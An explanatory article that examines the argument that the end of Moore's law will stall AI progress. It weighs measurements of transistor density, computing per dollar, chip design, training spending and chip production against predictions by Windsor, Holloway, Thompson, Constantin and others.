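# The claim that the end of Moore's law will stall AI progress

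## The argument and the people who have made it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are tiny electrical switches, and a modern chip uses billions of them to do arithmetic. As engineers made transistors smaller over half a century, computing became cheaper. AI developers have relied heavily on that cheap computing. They train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Transistors cannot shrink forever, so some writers have concluded that AI progress will stall, or at least slow down, when they stop shrinking.

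### What Moore's law describes

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, published his observation in a trade journal in April 1965. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *The End of Moore's Law* (2017), Moore plotted only four data points for integrated circuits, from 1962 to 1965, with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components. The count had doubled every year, and Moore correctly predicted that it would keep doing so until 1975. The doubling time later lengthened to about two years, and people came to count only transistors. To fit twice as many components into the same area, a manufacturer has to shrink each one to about 71% of its former width. After 25 doublings, a chip holds 33 million times as many components, and the equipment that makes it must be about 5,800 times more precise.

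Shrinking also brought Dennard scaling, named after Robert Dennard of IBM, which meant that power use per area stayed constant as transistors shrank. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the switching frequency. If engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by a factor k, then C falls by k and V² by k², while f can rise by k. Power per transistor falls by k², as does the transistor's area, so chips could become denser and faster without running hotter. A scientist who wanted a computer twice as fast had only to wait two years, as the Simons Foundation recalled in *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020). Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s, because at lower voltages transistors leaked too much current when switched off. Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, as Sarah Constantin notes in *The Transistor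 Cliff* (Asterisk, 2023), an essay on how the end of Moore's law would affect AI. Transistors kept shrinking, however, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip.

People who talk about the end of Moore's law may mean any of four measures. One is transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* plots a related measure, the smallest footprint of a transistor, which halved every 2.2 years until 2002. Another is the cost of each transistor, which was part of Moore's original criterion. By Constantin's account, density on the best chips was still growing exponentially in 2023, although cost per transistor had stopped falling in 2011. Kressel, writing for the OECD, also describes rising production costs per transistor alongside great progress in what chips can do. The third measure is energy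 per operation, which determines how much arithmetic a data centre can do with its power supply. The fourth is computing per dollar. Grace (2017), of the forecasting project AI Impacts, called this "price performance Moore's Law" and tentatively thought it looked slower than usual.

Computing per dollar matters most for AI because developers pay for arithmetic, not transistors. *Diminishing returns in machine learning part 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who rely on Moore's law, which concerns transistor density, when they argue about machine-learning hardware.

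### The accounting

Researchers count the arithmetic in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs per second. A model's training compute is the total number of operations its developers used to train it:

training compute = spending on the run × computation per dollar

Constantin writes the same quantity in physical terms, as training time × number of processors × peak FLOP/s × utilization rate. Utilization is the share of time the processors spend computing rather than waiting for data, which she puts at 30–75% at best. A richer developer can buy more chips or run them for longer. A faster chip at the same price raises computation per dollar.

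Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency expresses how little compute a fixed level of performance needs, which gives a second identity:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

Because the terms multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending triples each year, computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 and algorithmic efficiency doubles. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year. If chips stopped improving, it would still grow sixfold. Growth would stop only if the product of all three factors fell to one.

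### Four premises

*Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress*, a 2021 essay on the forum LessWrong, opposes the argument and summarizes it in one sentence: transistor progress has stalled and will soon reach a limit, buying ever more chips is uneconomical, and so scaling cannot improve AI much further. The full argument has four premises.

1. Transistor shrinking is ending. Measurements of transistor density test this.
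2. Computing will therefore stop getting cheaper. Measurements of computing per dollar test this, and they can come out differently from the density figures if designers get more arithmetic from the same number of transistors.
3. AI progress needs ever more compute. Studies of algorithmic efficiency test this by tracking how much compute a fixed result takes from one year to the next.
4. Nothing else can supply the growth. Records of spending and chip production test this for money, and the efficiency studies test it for software.

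### Predictions of a halt

Richard Windsor, an analyst at Edison Investment Research, made the argument in a September 2017 commentary reprinted in AIwire's *Artificial Super-Intelligence*. He was answering Elon Musk's warnings about machines more intelligent than people. Windsor wrote that computers would overtake human intelligence by 2040 if the trend of the previous 40 years simply continued. But the leading chips were already at 10 nanometres, and below about 5 nanometres, he wrote, "the laws of physics start to misbehave". Without a doubling every 18 months, improvement would "slow to a crawl". He thought alternatives to the silicon transistor were at too early a stage to take over in time, so superintelligence was too far off to worry about. He regarded the end of Moore's law as the real reason it was far off, though he also named three unsolved research problems: learning from much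 less data, carrying knowledge from one task to another, and getting AI to build its own models.

His threshold has not held up. By 2023 manufacturers were selling "3 nm" chips, but Constantin points out that such labels are marketing terms that don't match the size of any actual feature. The gate of a transistor in that generation is still 16 to 18 nanometres long. The number in a chip generation's name is therefore a poor guide to when chips will reach physical limits.

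Eric Holloway, who has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering, went further in Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* (2019). He argued against the futurist Ray Kurzweil's "Singularity", a loop in which AI improves itself without limit. Holloway said the basic techniques had hardly changed for decades. Backpropagation, the standard training method, dates from the 1960s and 1970s, and the convolutional network from the 1980s. He attributed recent gains to more data and to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform the same operation on many pieces of data at once. He also cited the data processing inequality, a mathematical result showing that processing a dataset cannot increase the information it carries about some quality. He reasoned that better AI therefore needs more data, which needs faster processing, which depends on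 Moore's law. When chips stop improving, he argued, the field will reach "peak AI", the point at which further investment no longer pays. He concluded that unlimited self-improving AI is impossible.

The inequality is a theorem, but Holloway concluded more from it than it supports. It limits what any algorithm can learn from a dataset, but it does not imply that present algorithms are near that limit or that reaching it takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. An algorithm could learn more from the same data on the same chip without violating it. His case therefore depends on the historical claim that better methods have contributed little.

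The technology site Slashdot carried the article on 5 January 2019 as *Will the End of Moore's Law Halt AI Progress?*, and the reader who submitted it wrote of "a fast halt". Holloway put it more softly, writing that improvements would cease "or else reach a point of ever-diminishing returns". Mind Matters, which had published Holloway, returned to the subject in *Is Moore's Law Over?* (2020), which quotes the journalist David Rotman as saying that the law had declined gradually rather than ended suddenly. Rotman also recalled a false alarm from 1999, when an Intel researcher saw "no known solutions" to the physical problems of making transistors smaller than 100 nanometres by 2005. By 2012, according to Brooks's figures, the industry had reached 22 nanometres.

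### Predictions of a slowdown

Most of the more careful proponents don't claim that progress will halt. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) gives the most quantitative version of the argument. Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, works best when a model has more parameters (adjustable numbers) than data points, so the parameters must grow along with the data. Training compute scales with the product of the two, so it grows with the square of the number of data points, n. In statistical theory, error falls at best as 1/√n. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times the data and sixteen times the compute, and compute grows at least as the fourth power of performance.

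Thompson and colleagues examined 1,058 research papers and found that compute had risen much more steeply with performance in practice than in theory. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, they estimated that compute had grown as the ninth power of performance (95% confidence interval for the exponent, 7 to 13.9). At that rate, halving the error takes 512 times the compute. Their more optimistic extrapolation implied that cutting the ImageNet error rate from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times more computing and cost about $100 billion on the hardware of the time.

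Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay that. They predicted that researchers would have to make deep learning far more efficient or move to other methods, and they took the gap between the ninth power and the fourth as a sign that large improvements were possible. They also granted that Moore's law had contributed little to the recent growth in compute. Training AlexNet in 2012 took five to six days on two GPUs, while training NoisyStudent in 2019 took six days on about 1,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips. Much of the growth came from running more machines for longer. They saw this as the problem, because costs then rise about as fast as compute.

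Constantin gave two independent reasons why transistors would stop shrinking around 2030. Heat would start to flip very small transistors at random, and the light that manufacturers use to print circuits cannot produce features much smaller than its wavelength. She thought stacked chips might still raise transistor density tenfold by 2030, and specialized designs might increase speed by up to another factor of ten.

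In Constantin's most pessimistic scenario, memory speed limits AI training. Over 20 years, peak FLOP/s had risen 90,000-fold, but the rate at which chips exchange data with standard memory had risen only 30-fold. If that rate became the limit, training compute could grow at most threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, which "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in 2025, though a product name is a poor measure of compute. Constantin also listed ways around the limit, including faster stacked memory and algorithms that fetch data less often. In her last section, "The End of Scaling: Not the End of AI", she acknowledged that progress might stall or speed up because of things less predictable than chips.

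*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* (2023), an EA Forum post by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, puts the slowing of Moore's law first among five limits on AI progress. The others are algorithms, data, the pace of scientific experiment and the unpredictability of the world. The writer expected progress to follow an S-curve, slowing as it nears a ceiling at roughly the level of a very intelligent person who has all human knowledge in mind. Several commenters disputed the limit on algorithms, arguing that better ones must exist because people learn from far less data than language models do. The writer replied that this had felt like the weakest of the five points. One commenter accepted the S-curve but expected it to level off far above human ability. The real disagreement is about the height of the ceiling, which the S-shape alone doesn't determine.

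The philosopher David Thorstad has made a related argument against runaway self-improvement. According to a summary of his *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he cites slowing hardware progress as one reason to expect diminishing returns, which compound over many cycles of self-improvement.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used hardware as one step among ten. By transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) they meant AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they set at $25 an hour. They estimated the probability of each necessary step, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied:

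0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

The first two numbers are the chances of inventing the algorithms and of finding a way to train them faster than people learn. The 0.16 is the chance that running such a system becomes cheap enough, and it reflects their doubt that any successor to the transistor will arrive in time. The later numbers are the chances of building capable robots, vastly expanding chip and power production, and avoiding regulation, deliberate delay, war, pandemics and depression.

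The hardware step has the lowest probability of the ten, but treating it as certain would raise the product only to 2.5%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but answered that theirs were properly conditional on one another. Their hardware step concerns the price of running a system, whereas the other proponents worry mostly about training. They expected "stunning advancements" over the next 20 years, not a stall, and much better odds of transformative AGI after 2043.

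### Accepting the end of Moore's law without the conclusion

Brooks agreed that Moore's law was over. He wrote in 2017 that features 5 nanometres wide would be only about 20 silicon atoms across, and he called it "a bit of a sleight of hand" to defend the law by counting calculations per dollar instead of components. Yet he expected "a golden new era of computer architecture". While ordinary processors doubled in power every two years, an engineer could expect them to overtake an unconventional design, as happened to the Lisp Machine and the Connection Machine, two experimental computers that grew out of MIT's AI laboratory. He thought new designs would have time to succeed once the doubling stopped, and pointed to GPUs and Google's TPUs as early examples. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* records that Jensen Huang, the head of the GPU maker Nvidia, was also saying by 2021 that Moore's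 law had finished.

The usual reply to the argument is that companies can spend more on each training run and buy AI accelerators, while researchers can find algorithms that need fewer operations. AI accelerators are chips specialized for the arithmetic of AI models, so they get more operations out of the same transistors. On AISafety.info, a site that answers common questions about AI risk, the page *Predictions about future AI* lists hardware progress, software progress and money among the clues to when advanced AI will arrive, but doesn't mention Moore's law. Thompson and colleagues had considered all three options and doubted they would be enough. They expected spending to become unsustainable and specialization to bring diminishing returns, and they suspected that finding better algorithms might itself take more compute.

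## Measurements of chips: transistor density and computing per dollar

Transistor density and computing per dollar rose at similar rates for decades. In the 2020s, density on the best chips has grown slowly, while computing per dollar has kept rising at least as fast as before.

### Transistor density

The LessWrong author Veedrac, whose 2021 essay opposed the argument, plotted the transistor density of leading chips over 50 years. It had doubled about every 2.5 years and grown more than 30 million-fold in total. The industry's roadmap projected that shrinking would continue until about 2028 and reach roughly a billion transistors per square millimetre. Nvidia's GPUs had about 50 million at the time of the essay, so Veedrac saw room for another 20-fold increase, and for more if manufacturers learned to stack layers of transistors. Veedrac also warned that such trends can end abruptly, as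 Dennard scaling had.

In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac compared the forecast with newer chips and found "a stark lack of progress". The benchmark in 2021 had been Apple's M1, a chip from 2020. In 2023 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, introduced its 3 nm generation, which raised transistor density by only about 35%. At the old pace, density would have quadrupled in five years. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the M1 had been ahead of the trend and TSMC was already producing 2 nm chips that had not yet reached the market.

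The worst results came from SRAM, the fast memory on the chip beside the arithmetic circuits. An SRAM cell in a later version of the 3 nm generation was the same size as one in the 5 nm generation. TSMC and Intel both promised denser SRAM for their next generations, but the gain was just under 20%. AI chips use SRAM to keep numbers close to the circuits that need them, and adding more of it takes up area that could be used for arithmetic. Veedrac thought the evidence was compatible with either side but "certainly favours Moore hitting issues", and regretted not having foreseen how much the SRAM limit would matter.

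The roadmap had also pushed back wiring with a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 8 nanometres from 2028 to 2033. It attributes some of the delay to other ways of saving space, such as moving the power wiring to the back of the chip, which makes each circuit smaller without shrinking any feature. Veedrac left open whether that means the industry has hit a plateau or has kept finding easier improvements. Arithmetic circuits were still getting denser, so the premise that shrinking is ending looks largely right about the trend but overstates how far it has gone.

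### Power as a limit

In the comments on the 2021 essay, a reader called jacob_cannell argued that power, not transistor count, already limited GPUs. A chip turns all the power it draws into heat, and customers can supply only so much power and remove only so much heat. If density doubles while the energy per operation stays the same, more of the chip has to sit idle at any moment. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. Cannell therefore expected computing per dollar to follow computing per joule.

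Veedrac replied that speed does not rise in proportion to power. High-end desktop GPUs ran so fast that halving their power would slow them only a little. A designer with extra transistors could therefore run all of them slightly slower and get more work from the same power supply. Nvidia's laptop GPUs, for example, used the same silicon as its desktop GPUs at lower power. Veedrac conceded that steady exponential growth would soon exhaust these savings, but thought GPUs had not reached that point yet.

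Cannell gave a 65% chance that GPUs would do about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028. Cannell expected most of the gain to come from better circuits for low-precision arithmetic, and only a factor of two from better transistors. In the review, Veedrac used the AI model Claude to estimate that the gain so far is about 2.9-fold for a fixed number format, which would reach roughly eightfold by 2028 if the trend continued. The prediction is still hard to grade because this estimate excludes gains from the move to shorter numbers, which Cannell had counted on.

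*What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases on AI chips and models, says that the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by roughly 40% a year and doubles about every 2.7 years. These rates are inconsistent, because doubling in 2.7 years takes growth of only 29% a year. Epoch's own example is closer to the slower rate. Between the A100 (2020) and the B200 (2024), Nvidia about tripled the computation per watt, a gain of about 32% a year. Nvidia's specifications support this figure, with the A100 performing 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 400 watts and the B200 about 2,250 trillion on 1,000 watts, 2.9 times as many per watt.

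The two rates may not match because they cover different chips or periods. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center*, also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, but for GPUs over the last 15 years. He contrasts it with Koomey's law, under which computing per watt doubled about every 1.5 years for decades. By that comparison, yearly gains in energy efficiency have fallen from nearly 60% to about 30%.

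Epoch also finds that watts per dollar spent on AI chips have stayed roughly flat. Cost and energy per operation have therefore fallen together, as Cannell expected, but this doesn't show that energy use determines the price.

### Computing per dollar

In 2022, Epoch AI merged two datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021, and fitted a trend to their price-performance, measured as FLOP/s per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic. It doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew about 33% a year, which is close to the historical growth of transistor density in Veedrac's plot. The 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years, but the confidence interval was wide (1.54 to 3.13 years). Epoch suspected that research labs had simply begun to buy better GPUs.

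A newer study by Epoch AI estimates what the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025:

price-performance in a quarter = combined speed of all chips sold ÷ total spent on them

Computing per dollar rose by about 49% a year after inflation (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024. Computing per dollar then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved from Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, to its Blackwell generation. By the last quarter of 2025, two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for almost four-fifths of the spending. A dollar spent on a GB300 bought 2.3 times as much computing as one spent on an H100. TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell chips with versions of the same manufacturing process, so smaller transistors can explain little of the jump.

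Twelve quarters and one change of generation are a weak basis for an annual rate. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. A longer comparison gives more support to the higher figure. A GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as fast, so it provides 37 times as much computing per dollar. Over nine years, that is also about 49% a year.

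The two studies differ in almost every choice of design.

| | GPUs released 2006–2021 | AI chips sold 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 470 models, including many not built for AI | 24 AI accelerators |
| Weight | Each model counts once | Each chip counts by the money spent on it |
| Speed | Peak 32-bit FLOP/s | Peak operations per second × bits per number |
| Price | One price per model | Estimated purchase price, or procurement cost for Google and Amazon |
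| Growth | 33% a year | 49% a year |

A spending-weighted average can rise without any chip improving, if buyers shift to products that were already better value. The average also mixes different kinds of price. Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's profit margin, whereas Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay only their manufacturing partners. On Epoch's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much computing per dollar as the H100, but an outside buyer would have paid more than Google did. This probably distorts the average only slightly, since the v6e accounted for less than 3% of spending in the last quarter.

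Both studies use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real programs don't reach. The newer one multiplies speed by the number of bits, so its 49% figure excludes a doubling of speed that comes from halving precision. Even the bottom of its interval, 36%, is slightly above the older trend, so computing is still getting cheaper despite the slowdown in density.

### How chips improve without much shrinking

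AI models spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor fetches instructions and data for each small step. A matrix unit instead passes numbers through a fixed grid of circuits that multiply and add, so it uses each number in more calculations per fetch. The circuit-board company ALLPCB reports, from limited data, that matrix units working with 16-bit numbers are roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Part of that gain comes from lower precision, because shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits and less data traffic. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed.

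Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, in their forecast of AGI, used three generations of Nvidia GPUs to illustrate how much design can add. Operations per transistor had roughly doubled each generation, they found, while density rose only 50% from the A100 to the H100. Nvidia's published specifications allow a closer look:

| Chip | Transistors (billions) | Density (millions per mm²) | 16-bit operations per second, per transistor | 8-bit operations per second, per transistor |
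|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 21.1 | 26 | 5,900 | – |
| A100 (2020) | 54.2 | 66 | 5,800 | 11,500 |
| H100 (2022) | 80 | 98 | 12,400 | 24,700 |

At 16 bits, the A100 performed no more operations per transistor than the V100. The figure doubles only if the A100 is measured at 8 bits, a precision its matrix units added. The H100, by contrast, was 3.2 times as fast as the A100 at the same 16-bit precision, with 1.5 times as many transistors and 2.1 times as many operations per transistor. Some of this improvement came from using more power, since the H100 draws up to 700 watts and the A100 up to 400.

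Manufacturers can also improve chips through packaging, by joining several pieces of silicon so closely that they work as one chip and placing stacks of memory chips beside them. The B200 consists of two large pieces of silicon, which gives it far more transistors than the H100. But the buyer also pays for twice the silicon, so the design raises speed per chip more than speed per dollar. The saving comes mainly from moving data over shorter distances.

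Memory speed, or bandwidth, was the limit in Constantin's most pessimistic scenario, and it still lags behind computing speed. ALLPCB gives doubling times of 4.1 years for bandwidth and 2.3 years for computing speed. According to the investment firm Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, low-precision computing speed rose at least 56-fold from the A100 to Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, while bandwidth rose 11-fold. The gap matters most in inference, or running a finished model. For each new piece of text, the chip has to read the model's active parameters and the stored state of the conversation from memory. When it serves only a few users at once, it performs one or two operations per byte it reads, though it is designed for two or three hundred. The arithmetic circuits then sit idle most of the time, so a higher peak speed helps little unless memory is also faster.

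### Whether these gains are running out

Epoch judged that chip designers had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025. Common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Under the usual rule, each halving roughly doubles speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 makes chips about eight times faster. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then 1, and Epoch sees little or no room for them.

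In *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu modelled what happens to GPU performance when transistors stop shrinking. Using data on 1,948 GPUs, they found that transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all past progress. They then projected both forward, assuming that transistors could not shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom. In their model, GPU progress stops between about 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. The H100 already reaches about 0.7 × 10¹⁴ on the same measure. But the measure is ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the model leaves out matrix units and lower precision, which supplied much of the recent improvement in AI chips. The projected limit is therefore better read as the point where shrinking stops helping, and AI chips could improve beyond it.

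Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for methods of running language models at low precision, made the broader case in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He argued that GPUs had reached their best performance for the money around 2018 and that later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as matrix units, stacked memory, and 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He expected the remaining gains, from better design of whole racks of chips, to run out soon too. In his account, the underlying problem is physical, because computing requires moving data as well as doing arithmetic, and smaller transistors do little to make moving data more efficient.

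Dan Fu, who works on the low-level software that runs AI models on GPUs, replied that current systems use only a small part of the arithmetic their chips can perform. He added that the models available in 2025 had been trained on older, smaller clusters, so they did not yet show the effect of newer chips. The gain from better software is also limited, since a program that uses 20% of a chip's peak speed can become at most five times faster. Dettmers's date is harder to defend, because Epoch's purchase data show a large improvement from the H100 to the GB300 even after removing the usual benefit of lower precision. Those data don't refute Dettmers's point about one-off features, but engineers have kept finding new ones for a decade, and he does not establish how many are left.

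Jason Li of Epoch AI built an index that compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. In November 2026, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combined the index with sales data and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing speed had grown 2.6-fold. Agents are models that carry out long tasks, and they reread a great deal of text while doing so. A related Epoch AI study, *Is a compute crunch coming*, represented their requests as 25,000 or 128,000 tokens (word fragments) of input for every 1,000 of output. Both of Li's growth figures include the purchase of more chips. Dividing one by the other removes most of that effect and leaves a gain of about 1.8-fold in useful capacity per unit of peak speed, which counting only FLOP/s would miss.

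Tests of complete systems give much larger ratios. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Forkast, a news site, reports about 91,500 agents per megawatt for a rack of 72 GB300-generation GPUs, roughly 20 times the H200's result. The H200 is a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. NVIDIA claims that Rubin produces up to 30 times more output per megawatt than the GB300 on one such task, at 160 tokens per second per user. These ratios depend heavily on the chosen task and speed, because an older system that can barely meet the target scores far below one built for it.

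Linking 72 GPUs into one rack is also the kind of step that Dettmers said could happen only once. The gains apply less to training than to inference. A training run processes very large batches of data together, so it does far more arithmetic on each byte it reads and depends more on peak speed, which has improved less.

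## Records of spending and chip production

The amount of computing a dollar buys grows by a third to a half each year, while the compute used to train leading AI models grows several-fold. Better chips can therefore explain only part of the growth in training compute. Most of the rest came from developers using more chips and running them for longer.

### An early measurement and an early warning

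OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations in the training run. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by chip speed, training time and an assumed utilization, usually a third. For AlexNet, the two methods agreed to within 10%. Compute in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and grown 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled about every two years, close to the pace of Moore's law. OpenAI thought GPUs and TPUs contributed to the acceleration, but that the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

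Budgets limit how long growth of that kind can continue. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system at the end of OpenAI's series, had probably cost about $10 million. At that pace, in 3.5 to 4.5 years an experiment would cost a technology company $20 billion, which was Amazon's or Google's entire annual research budget at the time. In five or six years, one would cost the US government 1% of GDP.

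Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, used this result to argue against people who took the trend as a sign that very capable AI was near. If compute had grown faster than they realized, he argued, then each unit of compute had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was harder to sustain. He expected progress "to slow down pretty soon".

Garfinkel was right about the compute trend. Training AlphaGo Zero in 2017 took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 3,000 times as much and the most in Epoch AI's records. That increase took nearly eight years, while on OpenAI's trend it would have taken a little over three. But compute kept growing exponentially at the slower rate, and over the same period AI systems went from playing Go to writing software.

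### How much of the growth came from better chips

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6). The estimate is less certain for recent years because Epoch AI has limited data on the leading companies' models after early 2025. A longer series in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows 4.4-fold annual growth since 2010.

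The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), by an international group of experts, accepted that GPU improvement might slow this decade because of physical limits on transistor size and energy efficiency. It argued that this would have "only a limited impact on scaling" because the number of GPUs had driven growth more than their speed. Opponents of the Moore's law argument rely on the same conclusion.

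The size of that impact follows from splitting the fivefold growth into its factors. For computing per dollar, 1.4 is a reasonable round figure between Epoch's two estimates:

growth in spending = 5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.6 per year

Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year fits this well. Since the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth comes from its logarithm:

share of cheaper computing = log 1.4 ÷ log 5 ≈ 0.21

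Cheaper computing therefore supplies about a fifth of the growth and spending about four-fifths. The same numbers show how long a thousandfold increase in training compute would take if either factor stopped growing:

| | Yearly growth in training compute | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 5× | 4.3 |
| Chips stop improving | 3.6× | 5.4 |
| Spending stops growing | 1.4× | about 20 |
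| Both stop | none | never |

If chips stopped improving, a thousandfold increase in the size of training runs would arrive only about a year late, but it would cost far more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million. A run a thousand times larger would cost about $120 billion if chips kept improving on trend and $500 billion if they stopped, so developers would reach any spending limit sooner without better chips.

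Better chips may also account for more than a fifth of the growth in compute. With Epoch's newer figure of 49% a year, their share rises to a quarter. The interim report gives compute growth of about fourfold a year since 2010 and hardware gains of about 30% a year, but adds that matrix units and lower precision contributed a further 10- to 100-fold. Over 14 years, those one-off gains would raise the share of better hardware from 19% to between 31% and 43%. Spending still accounts for more of the growth than hardware does, though by less than the report's wording suggests.

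Spending in this calculation includes the money paid to use chips for longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects them to stop lengthening around 2027, at about nine months. Beyond that length, a developer does better to wait and start with newer chips and better algorithms. To keep up the fivefold pace after that, the number of chips would have to grow even faster.

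The Moore's law argument is therefore weak until budgets level off, when it becomes strong. Windsor and Holloway predicted a halt or near-halt without considering spending, the factor that mattered most in the following years. Thompson and colleagues did consider it, and their doubt about whether spending could continue is the part of the argument that still needs an answer.

### How fast the industry is expanding

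Epoch AI measures the industry's output of AI chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. It estimates sales of each chip from company accounts, analysts and press reports, then weights them by the chip's peak 8-bit speed. For most of these estimates, the top of its uncertainty range is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI estimates that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s. Some of the data suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips ship in volume.

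Spending by the leading developers is growing faster than that. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that spending on compute is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums cover research and serving customers as well as training.

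Leading developers' computing power can grow faster than the industry's total for a while because they started with a small share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. With the AI laboratories of Google and Meta included, the share was probably still under half. The rest went to other cloud customers, smaller developers, and uses such as choosing what people see on social media.

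Leading AI companies could soon run out of room to grow faster than the industry. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

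Better chips also matter more to the industry than to the leading developers. Investment by the large cloud companies grows about 70% a year, and computing per dollar grows about 49%. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5, which matches the measured growth in new capacity. The match is partly luck, since the companies also buy land, buildings and ordinary servers. But it suggests that cheaper computing supplies about two-fifths of the industry's growth, twice its share in frontier training runs. The leading developers will depend more on chip progress as they run out of room to grow faster than the industry.

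### Money, memory and construction time

Until recently, the large cloud companies could pay for the expansion with cash from their own businesses. Epoch AI compared the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capital expenditure grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that it had already done so in the second quarter.

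On Epoch's trends, Oracle had already crossed, while Microsoft would not do so until 2028. All five companies remain profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years of its use. The companies have also raised their spending plans. According to The Next Web (2026), analysts' consensus forecast for AI investment in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

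Outside investors now have to cover the difference. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by issuing shares and that Amazon sold bonds. FactSet (2026) also reports financing through large leases. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. The companies can still raise money, but they are more exposed to a loss of investor confidence than when they paid from their own cash.

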